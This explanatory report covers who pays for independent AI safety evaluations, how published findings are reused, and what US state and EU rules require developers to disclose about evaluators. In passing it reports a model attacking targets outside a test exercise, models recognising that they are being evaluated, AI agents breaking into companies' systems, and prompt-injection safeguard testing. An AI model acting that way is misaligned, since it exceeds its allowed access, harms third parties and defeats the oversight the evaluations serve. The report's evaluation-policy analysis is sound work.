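# Free-riding on independent AI safety evaluation when the evaluator is named

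## What is independent AI evaluation, and why can people benefit from it without paying?

In an independent AI evaluation, an outside organisation (the evaluator) tests an AI model or reviews the safety claims of the company that built it (the developer). Downstream parties are those who rely on the result without having commissioned it, such as investors, customers, insurers and regulators. The practice is only a few years old. The British government's AI Security Institute started building its testing team in November 2023, and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, became a separate organisation at about the same time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that in late September 2026 executives of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House document promising to work with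 an independent auditor or evaluator.

### One model and its outside testers

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely available model at the time, along with a system card, a document that describes a model's abilities, risks and tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names several outside evaluators, including SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Before the release SecureBio tested several versions of Astra, including a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse dangerous requests. Excluding questions it refused, Astra answered 57.8% of SecureBio's virology test correctly, the highest score SecureBio had seen. A group of 36 virology experts had averaged 22.1%.

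The card gives SecureBio's scores but not how long SecureBio had to produce them. According to SecureBio's own disclosure, which NPR read, OpenAI had agreed to five business days of testing. SecureBio narrowed its work to fit, then got four days. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

Other companies then used the published results. Socket, a software security company, drew on tests by the security lab Irregular to describe Astra's hacking abilities to its readers in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Futurum Group, an analyst firm, covered the model's cyber risks and its effect on the market in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. Nothing in the public record suggests that either company paid for any of the testing.

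### What evaluators do

SecureBio's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, shows what one can contain. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) mostly covers capability tests, which measure what a model could do for someone who wanted to cause harm. The first tests were four sets of hard biology questions, with scores from PhD-level experts for comparison. In three further tests, the model had tools and a long task, such as rebuilding a published biological AI program from the scientific paper alone. SecureBio's virologists and molecular biologists also questioned a helpful-only version by hand.

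A safeguard test measures whether a model's protections hold. After OpenAI released Sol to a limited group of organisations, SecureBio gave it a mix of harmless, ambiguous and high-risk biology prompts. Sol answered 99% of the safe prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse over 90%. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems, tested Astra with 1,810 attacks that place a harmful instruction in a web page or file the model reads. OpenAI reports that the estimated success rate with 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for Sol.

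Some evaluators test whether a model misbehaves without being asked to. The AI Security Institute put Astra into simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out using the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.

An evaluator can also examine the developer's argument instead of testing the model. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR examined that argument in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), using some non-public material that Anthropic supplied, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim. This is a judgement about the argument, not a finding that the risk is high.

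Independent evaluations do not certify a model as safe. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* in 2024 that the science was too young for that, and evaluators who spoke to NPR in 2026 still doubted how far test results apply to real use.

### What thorough testing costs

Time is the most visible resource an evaluation takes. In its 2024 account, the AI Security Institute sorted its tests into tiers. Automated tests took a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. With manual work added, the testing alone took one or two weeks, and a deep assessment with full expert attack teams could take several weeks. SecureBio's four days with Astra would have fitted the lightest tier, though its assessment also included manual work. Short notice is common. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems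 can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

Evaluators also need access to models, which they cannot simply buy. SecureBio needed OpenAI to switch off its content filters. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra, but only two with fast access to a version whose written reasoning it could read. It could not read Sol's reasoning, so it had to use an older model for part of its comparison. By contrast, METR had access in the spring of 2026 to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, as its *Progress Report* (2026) describes.

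Computing power adds to the cost of evaluation. In one METR test of whether AI agents can speed up AI research, each of six models had a budget of up to $10,000 per run for computing and operating costs, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, and the test covered only a single task. Fully replicating a developer's own tests also takes substantial time and computing resources, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers.

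The field that has to meet these costs is small. Andrew Freedman, head of the policy nonprofit Fathom, put it at a few dozen organisations worldwide when he spoke to NPR. METR is among the best known and has fewer than 50 full-time staff. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, CNBC (2026) reported, against $13.6 million in contributions in the whole of 2024. (Commitments may pay out over several years, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.) Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during the year and raised $40 million. The leading developers have raised tens of billions of dollars and employ thousands of people. Money is not the only shortage, either. METR has struggled to hire enough researchers even after its fundraising, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating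 frontier AI systems?*

### Why a published verdict is a public good

Economists call something a public good if one person's use does not leave less for others and people who have not paid cannot easily be kept from using it. Street lighting is the usual example. To free-ride is to benefit from something without helping to pay for it. Free-riding need not be wrong, since an investor who reads a public safety report without helping to fund it is doing what its publisher hoped for.

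A published evaluation fits the definition of a public good well. A thousand insurers can read SecureBio's virology score without making it less useful to one another, and once the score is on a website, no one can charge for it. The testing that produces the score is expensive and is an ordinary private good, because expert hours and computing time are scarce and a developer can refuse access to anyone it likes.

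Suppose, for example, that a thorough test costs $1 million, and 200 companies that plan to use the model would each gain $20,000 from knowing the result. Together they would gain $4 million, so the test is well worth doing, but no single company would spend $1 million to gain $20,000. If all 200 split the bill, each would pay $5,000 and come out ahead, but any one of them would do better still by reading the report without paying. If enough of them reason this way, the test won't be done, or a cheaper one will replace it.

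People can also benefit without reading an evaluation. While testing Astra, Irregular found that the model could break into a widely used open-source database through a previously unknown flaw. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* says that Irregular is reporting such flaws to the people responsible for the software. Once they fix this one, everybody who runs the database will be safer. People benefit in the same way whenever a developer repairs a safeguard because an evaluator broke it.

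The clearest case of people relying on an independent evaluation without paying for it is METR's chart of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete on their own. That length has doubled about every seven months over six years. Wall Street investors study the chart for signs that the AI boom is speeding up or fading, as The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes. These investors have a great deal at stake but pay nothing for the chart. METR's money comes mainly from private philanthropies, and the AI companies give it free computing credits.

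An evaluation benefits society mainly through the people who rely on it without paying. But because they do not pay, there may be too little money or incentive for anyone to do the evaluation well.

Independent AI evaluation already shows signs of a funding problem. An article in Tech Policy Press describes growing demand for independent assessments with no suitable way to fund them, and calls philanthropy unpredictable and insufficient. It is harder to establish whether free-riding is the cause, because a young field can be short of money for other reasons and researchers have done very little to measure free-riding in AI.

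### Five things that can be made public

How much a downstream party gains from an evaluation depends on what it gets to see. "Disclosure" covers at least five separate things.

| What becomes public | What a reader learns | What a reader still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| That an evaluation took place | Someone outside the developer tested the model | Who it was, and whether they were competent |
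| Who did it (identity disclosure) | The evaluator's name | Whether it had two days or two months |
| On what terms (terms disclosure) | Who paid, what access the evaluator had, who controlled publication | Whether the tests covered the risk that matters to the reader |
| What the evaluator tested, and how (findings disclosure) | The tests, their settings, the versions of the model | How the model did |
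| What it found (findings disclosure) | Scores, failures, the evaluator's judgement | How the model will behave outside the tests |

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the short summary published alongside the Astra card, reaches only the first row. It mentions "external jailbreak testing", meaning attempts by outsiders to get past the model's refusals, but names no evaluator. The full card goes much further, though a developer does not have to complete the rows in order. The card names SecureBio and includes many of its findings but omits its testing time, which the card does give for Apollo.

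Evaluators often state the terms of their evaluations themselves. SecureBio promises to say in every public report whether it received funding, which versions of the model it had and for how long, and whether any redactions affect its conclusions. Canada's industry ministry, ISED, similarly argues in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that readers need enough detail to judge the quality and limits of an evaluation. It also argues that regulators, companies and individual consumers all use such reports to compare systems.

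Scores can mislead when they are published without methods. In June 2026 SecureBio reported that when Sol rebuilt published biological AI programs, it recovered an average of 82% of their original performance. In September the Astra card reported 83% for the helpful-only version of the new model. The card also compares the two models on the same six tasks, where Sol scored 69%, so the gain was 14 points rather than the 1 point a reader would infer from the headline scores. Presumably the June average was based on different tasks or a different version of Sol.

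An evaluator's name alone is worth much less than that. "Reviewed by METR" would accurately describe Anthropic's risk report but omit METR's view that the report does not support its own conclusion. "Tested by SecureBio" is equally true of Sol, which let through a third of the high-risk prompts. Apollo's name appears in the Astra card next to some very low rates of misbehaviour, but Apollo believes those rates are not substantial evidence either way, because its testing window was short and the model so often remarked in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. The name also does not show whether the evaluator was checking the developer's work. Developers sometimes bring in outside assessors for expertise or staff that their own teams lack, which the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes from confirming the developer's results or testing its claims by other methods.

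When an evaluator is named, readers can look for its own account of the work. Anyone who saw SecureBio in the Astra card could find the four days in SecureBio's own disclosure. That works only if the evaluator is free to publish, and the same evaluator may be free to publish with one developer but not with another. Anthropic, for example, sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers, according to UA.News' *Anthropic відкрила шістьом дослідникам METR доступ рівня співробітників*, a Ukrainian summary of reporting by TechCrunch. METR, in the top tier, has nearly the same access as Anthropic's staff and publishes its own assessments, which Anthropic has given up the right to block. SecureBio, in the bottom tier, runs narrow tests and needs Anthropic's permission to publish the results.

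## What do the rules require developers to say about who tested a model?

California, New York, Illinois and the EU all have rules that touch on outside testing of the most advanced AI models, but none expressly requires developers to tell the public who did the testing. California requires developers to summarize how far outside evaluators were involved, and New York will do the same from January 2027. From 2028, Illinois will require developers to publish an auditor's report, but the auditor's job is to check that the developer obeys the law, not to test the model. In the EU, evaluators' reports go to a regulator. Readers mostly learn evaluators' names from system cards, where developers include them by choice, and from the evaluators themselves.

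### SB 53 and the word "extent"

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its requirements about evaluators apply only to large developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

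A large developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the report to summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The report must also summarise any other steps the developer took to follow its safety framework. A system card that contains all this counts as a transparency report.

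The Act does not require developers to name their evaluators. A developer could write that two outside organisations tested its model for biological and cyber risks before release. This appears to satisfy the Act because it describes the extent of their involvement. A developer could also report that it used no outside evaluators. Its safety framework must describe its approach to using third parties, but the Act does not require it to use any.

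The Act doesn't define "extent", so how much the word covers is less clear. The law firm ZwillGen summarises the duty as disclosing whether third-party evaluators were involved, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes it as disclosing their involvement, if any. Both paraphrases are a little weaker than the statute, since simply answering "yes" hardly describes an extent. On a stricter reading, the developer would have to state which risks the evaluators examined, for how long and with what access. Practice varies even within one document. For example, OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gives Apollo Research's testing time but not SecureBio's.

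SB 53 requires the report to disclose some findings, because it must summarise the results of the risk assessments the developer carried out under its own framework. But the developer writes that summary. If METR had kept its criticism of Anthropic's risk report private, nothing in SB 53 would expressly have obliged Anthropic to publish it.

The main protection for readers is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. A developer that described a four-day test as exhaustive might break this rule. The ban does not apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

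Some evaluations fall outside the reporting duty. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, through a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model's escape from control. Developers therefore don't have to report who tested a chatbot for racial bias. Giving a model to an evaluator also doesn't count as releasing it, so early testing doesn't trigger a report.

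The public learns even less about models that a developer uses only internally. The developer sends summaries of its risk assessments for these models to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The Act does not require the summaries to mention evaluators, and it exempts the summaries from California's public records law. The public knows about METR's access to such models because METR published an account of it.

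### New York follows California, and Illinois adds an auditor

New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, takes its wording on evaluators from SB 53, so a developer that has already written its California report should have little to add on this point. Neither state requires an independent audit, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes in its comparison of the three state laws.

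The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in July 2026, repeats California's wording about the extent of evaluators' involvement, except that the summaries must also be machine-readable. Unlike California's law, it also requires a yearly audit by an outside party, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first counts as large, whichever is later.

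The auditor's report must include much of what was missing from the public account of SecureBio's work on Astra. It must list everyone who took part, describe the method and the information the auditor reviewed, and disclose any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a copy of the report on its website.

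The developer may redact the published copy to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each kind of redaction as far as it safely can. An auditor's name doesn't look like a trade secret or a security risk, so it ought to remain in the published copy, although the Act doesn't explicitly require this.

The Act requires an audit of the developer's compliance with one section, which covers the developer's safety framework, its transparency reports, and the truthfulness of its statements. Morrison Foerster calls this a safety audit of frontier models, but an auditor could probably do it by reading documents and interviewing staff, without testing any models. In 2028, a reader in Chicago may know who audited OpenAI's compliance but still have no legal right to know who tested its latest model for biological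 risks.

The auditor will probably know who tested the model. The Act gives it access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law, so it can check a vague phrase about "external testing" against contracts and test reports. If the developer has overstated the evaluators' role, the auditor can record this as a deviation from the Act, which should appear in the published copy of its report.

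State officials are entitled to little more than the public. The developer must send the redacted report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, and may keep the redactions when they ask for access to the report. Another provision exempts unredacted copies that officials hold from freedom of information requests, so the legislature evidently expected that officials would sometimes obtain them. The penalty for failing to publish is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

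### In the EU, the regulator learns more than the public

Under the EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers send information to regulators, whereas California's SB 53 requires publication, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. The code is voluntary, and developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused.

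Under the Code, a signatory writes a report on each of its most capable models for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. Measure 7.4 requires the signatory to include any available reports from independent external evaluators, within the limits of confidentiality agreements. It must also explain why it chose those evaluators, citing their qualifications. If it used none, it must show that one of the Code's exemptions applied. The AI Office therefore normally learns the evaluator's name, and it also learns the findings if the evaluator wrote a report that the signatory is free to share.

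Measure 7.4 requires a signatory to pass on reports only if they are "available", and it does not require an evaluator to write one. If a developer commissions a test and receives only a table of scores, the AI Office may have to rely on the developer's own description.

The public gets less information. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish a summary of the model report where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, the Code's term for large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The summary must describe in general terms the results of the risk assessment and the protections in place, but it need not name an evaluator.

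The Code requires outside testing, which SB 53 leaves optional. Appendix 3.5 commits signatories to having qualified outside evaluators test for each systemic risk, in addition to their own testing, with two exemptions. The first applies when a model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a suitable earlier model, so that earlier work can replace a new evaluation. The second applies when the signatory looked for a qualified evaluator in good time and found none. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days.

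There are only a few dozen evaluators in the world, so signatories could well rely on the second exemption. A signatory that does must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

An evaluator is "independent external" if it does not depend on the signatory financially, operationally or for its management, and if the signatory does not control its conclusions or recommendations. A signatory can therefore presumably pay an evaluator that has plenty of other income, but an evaluator that earned most of its revenue from one developer would be a harder case. The public cannot check whether an evaluator qualifies, because the signatory's explanation of its choice goes to the AI Office.

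### California's new rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors, neither of which requires developers to hire one. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary status, the independent verification organisation (IVO), for auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks.

The first law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires each auditor to give the state its business name and contact details, the Californian laws under which it works, its certifications, a short description of its services and a standard procedure for its audits. The state publishes this information online with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. Anyone can use the website to report an auditor for misconduct. The registry will show which businesses audit AI in California, but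 the law does not require it to show whom they have audited.

The auditor must write a report that sets out the audit's scope, its results and the evidence for them, any deficiencies, and how the company might fix them. The report must also describe the audit's limits, including anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in its access. This would be very useful to an insurer deciding how far to trust the audit. But the auditor delivers the report to the company, and AB 1405 does not require the company to publish it.

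Outsiders therefore have to ask the company. A guide to the new laws, published on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, advises investors to find out whether a company has commissioned an audit, what the auditor found and what the company did about it. A customer paying $20 a month can't insist on an answer the way an investor about to put in $50 million can.

AB 1405 also may not cover the evaluators that system cards name. The law applies to audits of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law. SecureBio's virology test instead measures what a model knows. A review of whether a developer follows its published safety framework would fit much better, because SB 53 legally requires developers to follow their frameworks. SecureBio could therefore keep testing models without appearing in the registry.

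SB 813 mainly sets the terms on which evaluators work. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives the final text, under which the state's Government Operations Agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is free of the assessed company's control. Its definition of independence closely resembles the EU Code's but leaves out financial dependence. The bill covers payment separately, allowing an IVO to charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates if the payment does not depend on the result.

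Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report that summarises its standards and methods and describes any changes in its governance or funding sources that bear on its independence. Because only changes in funding must be reported, an IVO that drew most of its income from the same developer every year would have nothing new to report about it, although its original application would have had to address conflicts of interest. The report need not list the developers the IVO has assessed or what it found. The first report is due no sooner than 12 months after the agency approves the IVO.

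SB 813 also touches on the reuse of earlier audits and the weight an audit carries in court, but it adds nothing to what the public will learn about who tested a particular model.

### Which deadlines apply

Accounts of the timetable conflict because Newsom brought some of the dates forward on 18 September. SB 813 gave the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish the requirements for becoming an IVO, and AB 1405 gave it until 1 January 2029 to open the registry. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) moves the first deadline to 1 May 2027 and the second to 1 December 2027.

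Mondaq's guide gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 for the registry. The signed order shows that the December date is correct. The guide's mistake may have arisen because the order identifies the registry only by a section number of the Government Code.

It will still become illegal on 1 January 2029 to carry out a covered audit in California without being registered, because that ban is in a separate section of AB 1405 that the order does not mention. For about 13 months before then, auditors will be able to register but will not have to.

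### What California may require next

The order, which came after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, also required the agency to report by 16 November 2026 on whether the state should go further. The agency had to consider several ideas, including placing IVOs inside the largest developers' laboratories and having an independent party verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers already file.

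The agency met the deadline. The report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", is dated 16 November, according to an account by the Turkish news agency Anadolu in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Newsom released it two days later. The report recommends that the state set minimum standards and require developers to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into test procedures and give state regulators their unredacted findings.

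This would make California's rules go further than those in Illinois, where the developer can redact the auditor's report before officials see it. It would also bring them closer to Europe's, which give the regulator more information than any other reader. The recommendations in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* include state standards for transparency but no specific duty to name evaluators publicly.

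Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI, observed that the report explicitly left to the legislature the questions of who pays the evaluator and who selects it. His comment appears in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026). CalMatters describes a suggestion that state officials might assign evaluations to auditors instead of letting developers hire them. Under that arrangement, officials would know who had tested each model, whether or not anyone told the public.

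None of this binds developers yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with them on independent verification starting in January. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing of frontier AI, thinks this is too slow and has asked Governor Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers.

There is no federal equivalent. Fox-Sowell (2026) reported in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* that Newsom called on the federal government to pass national rules when he signed the September laws. In early December, the FRONTIER Act and rival bills in Congress were still proposals. If Congress passes one, Illinois will let developers follow it instead of the state's rules only if it requires independent audits of a similar standard.

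### How evaluators' names become public

In practice, developers usually name their evaluators in the system card. OpenAI did so in the Astra card, although SB 53 would apparently have allowed it to call them only "outside evaluators".

Naming an evaluator can have legal consequences for a developer even when the disclosure is voluntary. A developer that says SecureBio tested its model for biological risks is making a statement about how it manages a catastrophic risk, so SB 53's ban on misleading statements should apply. The ban would presumably cover a claim about an evaluation that never took place. It is much less likely to cover a statement that names the evaluator accurately but omits how little time the evaluator had.

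Because naming evaluators is optional, a developer can also choose which ones to name. If three organisations tested a model and one was scathing, the developer could name the other two and refer to "additional external testing". It would still have to describe the extent of outside involvement honestly, so the report should give some indication of the third evaluation, but readers would not know whom to ask about it.

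Evaluators' own publications are the other main source of names, but evaluators can publish only what their contracts permit. Anthropic's terms for METR and SecureBio, for example, were different. The Code of Practice expects signatories to let evaluators control the publication of their findings, although confidentiality agreements can still restrict this. None of the American state laws gives evaluators a right to publish.

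The table sets out what each rule requires and leaves aside what developers disclose by choice.

| Rule | Who learns the name | Who learns the findings | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No one | The public, through the developer's summary | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | No one | The public, through the developer's summary | In force from 1 January 2027 |
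| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | The public learns who audited the developer, but not who tested the model | The public, through the developer's summary and a redacted audit report | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; audits start in 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | The AI Office | The AI Office, through any available reports; the public, through a summary | Voluntary, in use |
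| California, AB 1405 | The public learns which auditors are registered, but not whom they audited | The company that was audited | Signed; registry due by 1 December 2027, compulsory from 2029 |
| California, SB 813 | No one | No one beyond the audited company | Signed; IVO requirements due by 1 May 2027 |
| California, November 2026 recommendations | State regulators | State regulators, without redactions | Not binding |

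## Who relies on a named evaluator, and do they stop checking for themselves?

Once an evaluator's name and some of its findings are public, investors, customers, insurers, regulators, courts and rival developers can all use them, and some clearly do. It is much harder to tell whether they then do less testing of their own, which economists call crowding out, because nobody appears to have measured this for AI. The closest evidence comes from American mortgage lending before 2008, where lenders and investors did look less closely once someone else had given a favourable verdict.

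### Harmless and harmful reliance

Relying on someone else's test often saves money without making anyone worse off. The California Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR used about $400,000 in computing credits to investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI provided the credits free. If 50 insurers each repeated the investigation, they would use about $20 million of computing and mostly learn what METR had already published.

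One or two repeats might still be worthwhile. METR worked with a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack, so an investigator using a different model might notice something METR missed.

Relying on a named evaluator does harm when the evaluation didn't cover what the reader needs to know. Suppose a bank wants a model to reply to customers' messages, and needs to know whether one customer could trick the model into revealing another's account details. SecureBio's virology score is irrelevant to this. Gray Swan's attacks on Astra are more relevant, since they hid harmful instructions in material the model read, but the bank will connect the model to its own software and data. If the bank cancels its own test because it sees two respected names in the system card, nobody will have tested the risk that matters most to it.

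### Investors

An investor wants to know whether a model might cause an accident, a lawsuit or a ban that would lower the developer's value. Without outside evaluations, it would have to hire its own specialists and persuade the developer to let them in. A large investor could easily afford this, since $400,000 is trivial next to Anthropic's expected value of more than $1 trillion (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). But an investor can't simply buy access to an unfiltered model or a developer's internal records, and someone buying ten shares through a phone app has no realistic way to get either.

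The lawyers' guide on Mondaq advises investors to ask about audits, and to ask further questions if there are unresolved deficiencies or no audit at all, because either may affect a company's exposure to lawsuits. Used this way, an audit helps an investor decide where to look. The risk is that an investor asks nothing more after a clean audit, even though the auditor may have checked only whether the company followed its own procedures.

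On 26 October 2026, Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst advised investors to look in the filing for information about safety incidents, governance, testing and monitoring. The filing gives them reasons to be cautious about any test result. According to CBS News, Anthropic acknowledges in it that new models may develop too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them. A draft quoted in Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors* says that models may recognise when someone is evaluating them, which significantly limits what Anthropic can learn about their safety.

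Investors can't treat the financial regulator as a substitute evaluator either. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that neither the Securities and Exchange Commission nor any other regulator has judged whether the document is accurate or adequate. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company does intend to accept evaluators embedded in its offices.

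In a separate public document, Anthropic names METR, the British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, as organisations that have tested its models. Developers evidently expect readers to care about such names, but that doesn't show that investors act on them. The best evidence that investors use an evaluator's work is still their use of METR's task-length chart, which measures capability, not safety.

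### Customers

Without an independent evaluation, a customer choosing between AI models would have to try each one on their own work. A large bank can do this, but a dentist buying a chatbot to book appointments probably can't, so she must trust the seller or look for an outside opinion. Economists call something a credence good if buyers cannot fully judge its quality even after using it, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to AI models.

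Dave and colleagues also simulated customers choosing models by published scores. The simulation has 51 kinds of customer, who differ in what they need and in how far they trust scores over their own experience. Scores affect which model a customer picks, but satisfaction depends on how well the model does what that customer needs. The simulated tests gave too much weight to reasoning and coding, and in later rounds too little to safety, so a high-scoring model could disappoint. When the evaluator kept the test questions and their weighting secret, the gap between scores and satisfaction shrank on most tests but grew on a few. Dave and colleagues built the mismatch into the simulation and offer the results as hypotheses, so the simulation illustrates how reliance could go wrong but doesn't show how often it does.

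Actual customers do not seem to be asking for much outside checking. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance*, from a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, finds that demand for independent assurance falls short of its value. ("Assurance" is a broad term that includes both audits and tests of models.)

Free-riding would produce weak demand, because each customer would wait for another to pay. But Partnership on AI describes other causes that would have the same effect. Buyers may not appreciate the risks, or they may doubt the quality of the organisations offering to check. Weak demand is therefore poor evidence that customers are relying on anybody, and some may not have thought about the question at all.

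Large buyers could change this through their purchasing rules. A hospital group could refuse to buy any system that no outsider has assessed, so a seller that wanted the contract would have to commission an assessment. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 assurance professionals and other experts, and concluded that procurement can help. They suggest that policymakers encourage deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, to rely on assurance.

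That is good advice only if the assessment fits the deployer's use. A hospital, for example, needs to know things about a model that a social media company doesn't. Groves and colleagues themselves warn that a single standard can't easily support an overall judgement of a system, because general-purpose models have so many uses.

The phrase "third party" can also mislead buyers. Groves and colleagues call an evaluator a second party if it has a contract with the company it assesses, and a third party only if it does not. SB 53 and most developers use the phrase more loosely, for any evaluator outside the company.

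An official title may encourage customers to check less. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed SB 813 partly because state designation as an IVO could "convey credibility to customers, courts, and the public". It argued that the bill set too few minimum qualifications to justify this trust. The group has a stake because IVOs might assess its members, but the worry is reasonable. Although SB 813 requires the state to post a notice that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI model, probably few customers will read it.

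### Insurers

Insurers have a strong reason to care whether a test of an AI model is right, because they pay when the model goes wrong. To set a price, they must estimate how often customers will claim and how much each claim will cost. Car insurers can use decades of accident records, but insurers of AI agents have very little history, so test results look like an obvious substitute.

However, the results are hard to turn into a price. For example, to use Gray Swan's 8.5% success rate against Astra, an insurer would need to know three things that aren't in a system card: how often real criminals will attack its customer, whether they are as skilled as Gray Swan, and what a successful attack would cost.

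Partnership on AI expects insurance to eventually increase the use of independent assurance, but says that assurance must develop further before insurers can do this fully. It also expects insurance to deal mainly with legal liability, which leaves out many of the harms that safety evaluators study.

Some insurers do their own checking. Armilla, a Canadian company that began offering cover for chatbot errors with Lloyd's of London insurers in 2025, assesses a customer's model before insuring it. One would expect this when the published tests don't address the use being insured. There is little public evidence that any insurer bases its prices on the evaluations named in system cards.

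### Regulators and courts

Regulators have too few specialists to repeat every test, so they deliberately rely on other people's work. The EU's AI Office, for instance, receives any available reports from a developer's outside evaluators. This reliance is mostly harmless, provided the regulator can see what each evaluator covered and can ask for more.

SB 813 also allows limited reuse of earlier work. Under the final text, as reproduced by the bill-tracking site GovBuddy, California's Government Operations Agency must avoid duplicate work, as far as practicable, by accepting reports and audits prepared to meet "substantially similar requirements". Mondaq's guide calls this a significant saving for companies that have already paid for audits under other standards, though it cautions that they would have to check for gaps.

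That reading is probably too generous. The provision covers reuse only "for purposes of this section", and the section is about how an organisation qualifies as an IVO. SB 813 doesn't require developers to have an audit, so the provision can't excuse them from one. It probably most helps applicants that can submit an existing assessment of their own competence instead of paying for a new one.

Under SB 813, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from the development, modification or use of an AI system, if the auditor followed a standard identified under the law. A developer could cite the audit to argue that it took reasonable care, and the injured person could reply that the auditor never examined the feature that caused the harm.

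Legislators' original proposal, from March 2025, was much stronger. It would have given a developer immunity from civil lawsuits if an approved private body had certified its model (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations*, 2025). A court would have had to accept the certifier's verdict even if the certifier had missed the defect.

The final wording still leaves room for free-riding because it does not say who must have commissioned the audit. Suppose a patient sues a hospital over bad advice from a chatbot. The hospital might argue that the developer's audit is relevant to its defence, even though it neither paid for the audit nor checked whether the auditor had considered medical use. A court could give this argument little weight, but the statute doesn't rule it out.

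It is also unclear which audits count. The Business Software Alliance complained in August 2026 that the bill did not explain who identifies a standard or how, and the final text doesn't either. The group predicted that companies would feel pressure to get audits defensively, and asked legislators to specify that not having an audit could not by itself establish fault. The signed law provides only that failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability.

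### Rival developers and the EU's "similarly safe" exemption

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) comes closest to letting one evaluation formally replace another. It lets a developer skip outside testing for a risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

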